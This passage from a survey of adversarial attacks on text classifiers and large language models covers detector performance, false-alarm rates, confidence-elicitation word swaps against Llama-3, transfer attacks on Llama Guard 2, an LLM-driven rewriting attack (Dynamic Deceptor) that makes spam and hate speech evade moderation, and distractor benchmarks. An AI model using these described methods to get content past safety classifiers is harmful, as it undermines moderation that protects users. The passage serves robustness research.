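Detectors that rely on rare or improbable words have more trouble catching an attack that follows stricter rules. The perplexity check finds less than half as many TFAdjusted texts as TextFooler texts, and FGWS also does worse on TFAdjusted. The other three detectors do about equally well on both attacks. RDE and GradMask respond to the victim model's internal state, which a swap that fools the model disturbs even if the new word is a good synonym. TFAdjusted may also succeed mostly on texts that the classifier was unsure about, where masking a word or two easily restores the original answer.

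BAE is the hardest attack for both the perplexity check and FGWS to detect. Its replacement words come from BERT, so they fit the sentence and are often common, and the altered text can look normal to a program even when its meaning has changed. BAE's texts preserved meaning poorly in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

FGWS detects TFAdjusted less reliably than TextFooler, but TFAdjusted is not the greater threat because it fools the classifier far less often. On IMDB, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 99% of the attacked texts in the benchmark, and FGWS missed 15.4% of those successes, so about 15% of attacked texts fooled the classifier and escaped detection. TFAdjusted succeeded on 11%, and FGWS missed 27.4% of those, which leaves 3%. TFAdjusted's detection figures are also less certain because it has so few successes. Its success rate on AG News was 5%, so the benchmark can hold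 only a few hundred successful texts.

Text length affects some detectors more than strictness does. RDE detected 66.1% of TextFooler attacks on SST-2, whose texts have a median length of 16 words, compared with 96.6% on IMDB. For BAE attacks on SST-2, RDE detected 48.0% and FGWS detected 34.7%. Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard on SST-2. Its results on longer texts may not carry over to texts this short, because masking five pieces of a 16-word sentence could remove almost a third of it.

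### False alarms when attacks are rare

The benchmark tests use roughly equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. A real service probably receives far more unaltered texts than altered ones, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false there, even if its error rates stayed the same.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 texts and one in 1,000 is altered. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% gives these results:

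| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unaltered | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Of the 5,085 alarms, 90 are real, or 1.8%. In general, if π is the share of altered texts, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

Even at 100% detection, only 2.0% of alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of the 10% at which Yoo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues report their main results.

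Yoo and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. When they tested TFAdjusted on IMDB with about one altered text for every nine unaltered ones, RDE's F1 fell from 95.0% to 73.7%, although its detection rate stayed at 98.8%.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged text. Yoo and colleagues consider a company that analyses reviews to learn what its customers think. Discarding 5% of honest reviews would do little harm to its analysis, unless the detector mostly discards one kind, such as reviews full of names. A platform that blocked accounts after a single alarm would mostly block honest users. It could do better by running the detector only on accounts that already look suspicious, for example because they have sent many near-identical texts. If half of the texts from these accounts were altered, about 95% of the alarms would be real.

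### Gaps in the tests

Most of these results, including those for FGWS, RTD-Guard and GPS, come from standard versions of published attacks, which were not designed to evade the detector. Yoo and colleagues, however, tested RDE against an attacker who knows how it works but lacks full access to the model. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random altered text as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. For TextFooler on IMDB with BERT, RDE's AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7%, and adjusting the model with 80 previously detected texts raised it to 95.6%. They also found that an attacker with full access could evade RDE, but only with texts that had more grammar errors and strayed further from the original meaning.

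The standard tests also leave out failed attacks. When Yoo and colleagues included them, RDE did much worse on BAE and TFAdjusted, which fail often. Some failed attempts are almost identical to the original text, so a detector can hardly tell them apart. Failed attacks don't reduce the classifier's accuracy, but an operator who wants to identify attackers would still want to detect them.

Distractor sentences are the largest gap in these evaluations, none of which includes AddSent or AddAny. All the victim models are text classifiers. AddAny's word sequences would probably be easy to detect, but it is hard to predict whether AddSent's distractors would be. ELECTRA's discriminator might flag "Central Park" in a sentence about a television company, but a distractor with a plausible name and consistent wording contains no word that looks replaced. Position is not a reliable clue either, because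 a distractor can appear anywhere in the passage, as in Wang and Bansal's AddSentDiverse.

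## Whether large language models fall for the same attacks

A large language model can classify text without training for the task. The operator writes a prompt that names the labels and includes the text, and a program matches the model's reply to a label. The same model can also answer questions about a passage. Many commercial models return only text, without the probabilities that TextFooler and the genetic attack need. Researchers can still run TextFooler on open models they host themselves, as *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) did with fine-tuned models of up to 2.7 billion parameters.

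Some papers use the term "large language model" for much older and smaller systems. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, report that BERT-Attack fooled its targets 80% to 100% of the time with about 85 to 135 queries. The targets were BERT, RoBERTa and three similar models, so the result is not evidence about chat models such as GPT-4o.

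### Word swaps made against the model itself

An attacker who can't see a model's probabilities can prompt the model to rate its own confidence. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) builds a word-swap attack on these ratings. For film reviews and news items, one prompt requests 20 guesses at the label. A second requests a confidence rating for each guess, on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". The attack converts the ratings into 1 to 5 points and adds them up for each label. It then uses each label's share of the points, adjusted by small constants, as that label's probability.

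Suppose, with only three guesses, the model answers "positive" with the highest confidence, "positive" with high confidence and "negative" with low confidence. "Positive" gets 5 + 4 = 9 of 11 points, or 82%. After a word swap, the same three answers might get medium, low and medium confidence. "Positive" then gets 5 of 8 points, or 63%, so the attack counts the swap as progress.

The search picks up to five words at random, tries replacing them with their neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding, and keeps a swap if it lowers the correct label's share. Every altered text must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. The table gives the results for two open models from 2024, neither fine-tuned for the tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning.

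| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 42 |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 60.2% | 32.7% | 45.7% | 11 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 25 |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 43 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 11 |

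Two label-only attacks designed for BERT-type models, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, succeeded on 8% to 31% of the same texts and did worse than the new attack in all six cases. They also needed more queries per success, between 20 and 184. The query counts make the new attack look somewhat more efficient than it is, because each of its tests of a candidate involves two prompts and long replies. The new attack took about 24.5 hours against Llama-3-8B on AG News, compared with 4.6 hours for TextHoaxer.

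These success rates are far below the 80% to 95% that TextFooler achieved against BERT, but they don't prove that the larger models are more robust. Unlike TextFooler, this attack changes at most five words, chosen at random. Formento and colleagues found that the success rate rose when they allowed more word changes and more candidates.

The StrategyQA figures are also hard to interpret because guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a model that scores 60% probably answers many questions correctly on a weak basis. If an attack tries ten rewordings of such a question, one of them may well produce the other answer.

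An attacker can use this method only if they can add the request for confidence to the prompt or if the product already displays the model's confidence. Someone who posts a comment on a moderated website normally controls only the comment.

*LBA*, the label-only attack from 2026, needs no such request, and its six victim models include LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o. Like the label-only genetic attack, it starts with a text that already fools the model and works backwards, repeatedly proposing a new synonym at one of the altered positions. It submits each proposal to the model with a probability that is higher if the new text is fluent and close to the original, and if changes at that position have often flipped the label before. The attack can return to the same position later, whereas many rival methods settle on one word and move on. The paper reports better results than those rivals on all its measures.

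### Altered texts made for other models

Early robustness tests of chat models mostly reused existing altered texts. AdvGLUE, a benchmark from 2021, collected texts from TextFooler, BERT-Attack and other methods for tasks such as sentiment and entailment. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language models, uses 576 of its texts. Because AdvGLUE is older than the chat models, it tests whether attacks made for other models transfer to them, and a high score doesn't show that a model would withstand a new search. Its successor, AdvGLUE++, contains word swaps optimised against three open models, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, so it also tests transfer when used on any other model. PromptBench, another early benchmark, mainly altered the instructions given to the model rather than the text to be classified.

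Newer models may also have been trained on old test sets. AdvGLUE has been public since 2021 and the AddSent passages since 2017, and Meta still used AddSent as a test in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A model that saw these texts with their answers during training could score well without being any better at ignoring distractors or recognising synonyms. A fresh search produces altered texts that were not in any training set, although the original reviews may have been.

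*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested whether attacks on BERT and RoBERTa also work on Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta based on a large language model. It used gradients to alter texts until BERT or RoBERTa misclassified them, then ran the successful ones through Llama Guard 2. On ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech against demographic groups, 8% to 15% of these texts changed Llama Guard 2's answer from correct to wrong. Among the toxic texts alone, the figure was 31% to 42%.

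On Jigsaw, a dataset of rude and offensive comments, only 1.8% to 3.1% transferred. Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of Jigsaw's toxic comments even before the attacks, because its safety categories don't cover ordinary rudeness. The attacks therefore had few correct answers to change, so the low transfer rate isn't a sign of robustness. Transfer can also be much stronger when the attacker builds a substitute model for the purpose, as in TDOA's attack on GPT-4.1.

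*FLUKE* (2025) tested older and newer models with small edits that were not optimised against any model, and the edits had little effect on either group. In one set of results, which apparently gives the share of answers that each edit changed, the figures for spelling errors were 4% for BERT and 0% for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. For replacing a word with a related form, they were 3.4% for both BERT and GPT-5, and 4.6% for DeepSeek R1. These differences mean little because the margins of error are several points wide. BERT barely reacted to these edits even though it is highly vulnerable to searched word swaps, so GPT-5's low figures are weak evidence that it would withstand a search.

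### Attacks written by a language model

A language model can also write the altered text. It can reorganise whole sentences, which a list of synonyms doesn't allow. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, published in the Findings of EMNLP, describe an attack of this kind named Dynamic Deceptor. It uses one language model in four roles, each with its own prompt, and needs only label-only access to the target:

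1. The first role explains why the target gave the text its label. It might point to the phrase "free offer" in a spam message.
2. The second turns this explanation into instructions for rewriting the text.
3. The third follows the instructions and writes a new version.
4. The fourth rates the similarity of the two versions from 1 to 10. A rewrite needs at least 7 if GPT-4o does the rating, or 6 if Llama-3-70B does.

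If the target still gives the correct label, or the similarity is too low, the second role revises its instructions. The attack allows up to eight rounds of feedback, so the target receives about ten texts at most. With GPT-4o, the attack cost an average of 7 cents per text. A simpler version, Static Deceptor, skips the first two roles and cost 1.5 cents.

The test texts were all spam, hate speech, toxic comments or false political claims, and the attack was meant to make them look harmless. In the table, the attacking model is the same as the target. The accuracies after the attack are calculated from the published success rates.

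| Texts | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: success rate | Llama-3-70B: accuracy | Llama-3-70B: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 99% → 48% | 51.5% | 96% → 35% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 95% → 50% | 47.4% | 99% → 38% | 61.3% |
| Hate speech | 93% → 3% | 96.8% | 89% → 1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 100% → 25% | 75.0% | 100% → 14% | 86.0% |
| False political claims | 87% → 30% | 65.5% | 69% → 0% | 100% |

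The attacker doesn't need to know which model the target is. When GPT-4o rewrote the texts and Llama-3-70B classified them, the success rate was between 48% and 93%, depending on the dataset. Complete rewrites often changed both models' answers, but PromptAttack, a 2023 method that asks a language model for fixed kinds of simple edits such as typos and synonyms, succeeded on at most 1.2% of the texts.

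### Whether the rewritten texts keep their label

Many of these rewrites are probably no longer hateful, toxic or false, in which case the target's new answer is correct. In one published example, a tweet rates a woman on a scale of 1 to 10 and calls her an insulting name. The attack's instructions specify a "respectful and non-objectifying" version, and the rewritten tweet calls her "this person". A classifier that does not label the rewritten tweet as offensive has not clearly made a mistake. In another example, the false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee was changed to say he "supported" it, which could be true.

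Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that, when they inspected the texts, the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive, and that spam often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers. A spammer could put the links back, but someone who wants to insult a person gains nothing from a polite version. The success rate on hate speech, the highest for GPT-4o, is therefore among the least convincing.

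Doubtful labels could also explain why the rewrites transfer so well. The researchers gave the successful rewrites to other classifiers, which mislabelled between 68% and 100% of them, including all the rewritten hate speech. If a text has lost its hateful content, any good classifier will label it harmless, and the test will count this as a successful transfer.

The attack uses a language model to score similarity, and the scores can be wrong. Llama-3-70B gave high scores to many Static Deceptor texts that contained only short fragments of the original message. GPT-4o was more reliable. It gave 1 out of 10 to two sentences calling the same project "a complete success" and "a complete failure", whereas the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gave them a similarity of 0.82. The encoder gave only 0.29 to a spam message and a rewrite that served the spammer's purpose equally well.

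Na and colleagues used a language model to generate the texts for their attack, then asked four people to label them and rate their meaning and naturalness. They report that the texts preserved the original meaning well and read more naturally than those from other attacks. But four raters is a small sample, and a favourable result for this method doesn't validate one whose instructions explicitly call for removing the offensive content.

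Word-swap attacks on large language models may also change the text's meaning. In an example from Formento and colleagues, the attack changed a film review from "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama-3-8B's answer changed from positive to negative. The altered review passed the similarity check, but some readers might also give it a less favourable label, because "refreshingly" was the clearest praise in the sentence and "blithely" suggests carelessness.

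Ordinary detection methods rarely catch the rewritten texts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a perplexity check missed at least 91% of Dynamic Deceptor's texts, because they read like normal messages. Another language model, asked to spot altered texts, missed at least 95%. Paraphrasing each text before classification restored the correct label for 16% to 25% of the spam, but for at most 10% of the other texts. Paraphrasing tends to make hateful text milder still, so it can't recover what the attack removed.

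### Misleading passages

Repeating the words of the question, as AddSent does, seems to work less well on a large language model than on older systems. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) inserted search queries or their keywords into passages, then tested whether three models would rate the passages as highly relevant to the query. Very few of these insertions fooled GPT-4o, but many fooled both smaller models, the search model BGE-large and the ranking model MonoT5-large.

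Distractors with more plausible content can still greatly lower a model's scores. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a benchmark that adds text to questions from 11 existing datasets. One version of each question comes with a random, unrelated document, and another comes with a distractor that a language model wrote for that question. Neither version involves a search against the victim model, so the second is closest to AddOneSent. The table shows scores on two datasets that require combining facts from several documents.

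| Model | MultihopRAG: no distractor | Random document | Tailored distractor | MuSiQue: no distractor | Random document | Tailored distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

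All four are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest scores on the original questions, but tailored distractors cut those scores by more than half. The same distractors lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on MultihopRAG by only about 5 points. But on SealQA, a third set of retrieval questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 65.6 to 64.0, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 60.4 to 37.6. A model's resistance to distractors therefore can't be inferred from its score on the original questions or from a single dataset.

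The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest model tested on the original questions. It is based on a harmonic mean over all 11 datasets, which cover tool use and values as well as question answering. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest score, and this model scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests. The model's score on MultihopRAG fell from 73 to 26, a drop of 64%.

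Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that might help the model, whereas AddSent's crowdworkers rejected any that conflicted with the correct answer. If a tailored distractor states a false fact in the style of a reliable source, a model that repeats it has relied on the wrong document, which is a somewhat different error from misreading the passage. The difference matters for products that search the web before answering, because they have to judge which sources are reliable as well as read them correctly.

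Training helped only a little with retrieved passages. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for correct answers and for identifying the useful information in its written reasoning. With tailored distractors, its score rose from 29 to 32 on MultihopRAG and from 17.5 to 20.5 on MuSiQue. Changing the prompt alone gave 31 on MultihopRAG and 22 on MuSiQue.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

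A distractor in a mathematics problem can work just by supplying a number that the model might use, even if it doesn't suggest a wrong answer. If Mia buys six pens at 2 euros each, adding "Her brother buys four pencils" doesn't change the 12 euros she pays, but a model may include the pencils in the total. Shi, Chen and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GSM-IC, a set of school-level word problems with an irrelevant sentence in each.

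Later studies found the same weakness in newer models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added two irrelevant details to school problems in Bangla, varying the details to fit the context of each problem. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 dropped by about 20%, and both models often used the irrelevant details in their reasoning.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added between 1 and 15 irrelevant statements to generated problems, and all six models tested got worse as the number rose. The decline was steeper for problems with more steps. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy, a measure of the reasoning itself, fell from 43% with one added statement to 19% with 15.

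Reasoning models cope better with distractors but use more tokens (words or pieces of words). *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bangla problems containing several kinds of distractors. Qwen 2.5 (3B), which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset, even with five worked examples in its prompt. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as the ordinary models. The best of them, Qwen3-8B, averaged 71.4%. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for someone or something related to the subject of the problem, such as how many pencils the subject's brother has.

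A model's accuracy can drop only slightly partly because it was low to begin with. In the same study, Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on one dataset, but it had solved 26.4% of the original problems.

NoisyBench includes harder mathematics from AIME 2025, an American competition for school students. Tailored distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.7 to 83.2 and gpt-oss-120b's from 93.0 to 90.0. DeepSeek-R1-0528's score fell much further, from 76.0 to 41.4. The competition has only 30 problems, so the first two drops amount to about one problem each and the third to about ten.

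Longer reasoning does not reliably protect a model against distractors. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on problems with distractors declined as the models wrote more reasoning. *DAGGER* reports better results for reasoning models, but the findings are compatible because *DAGGER* compares different models, while Lee and colleagues compared longer and shorter answers from the same models. Part of the decline may also occur because confusing problems lead a model to write more. In the wrong answers, attention to the distractor's words was especially high, so the models may have used the extra steps to work with the irrelevant numbers.
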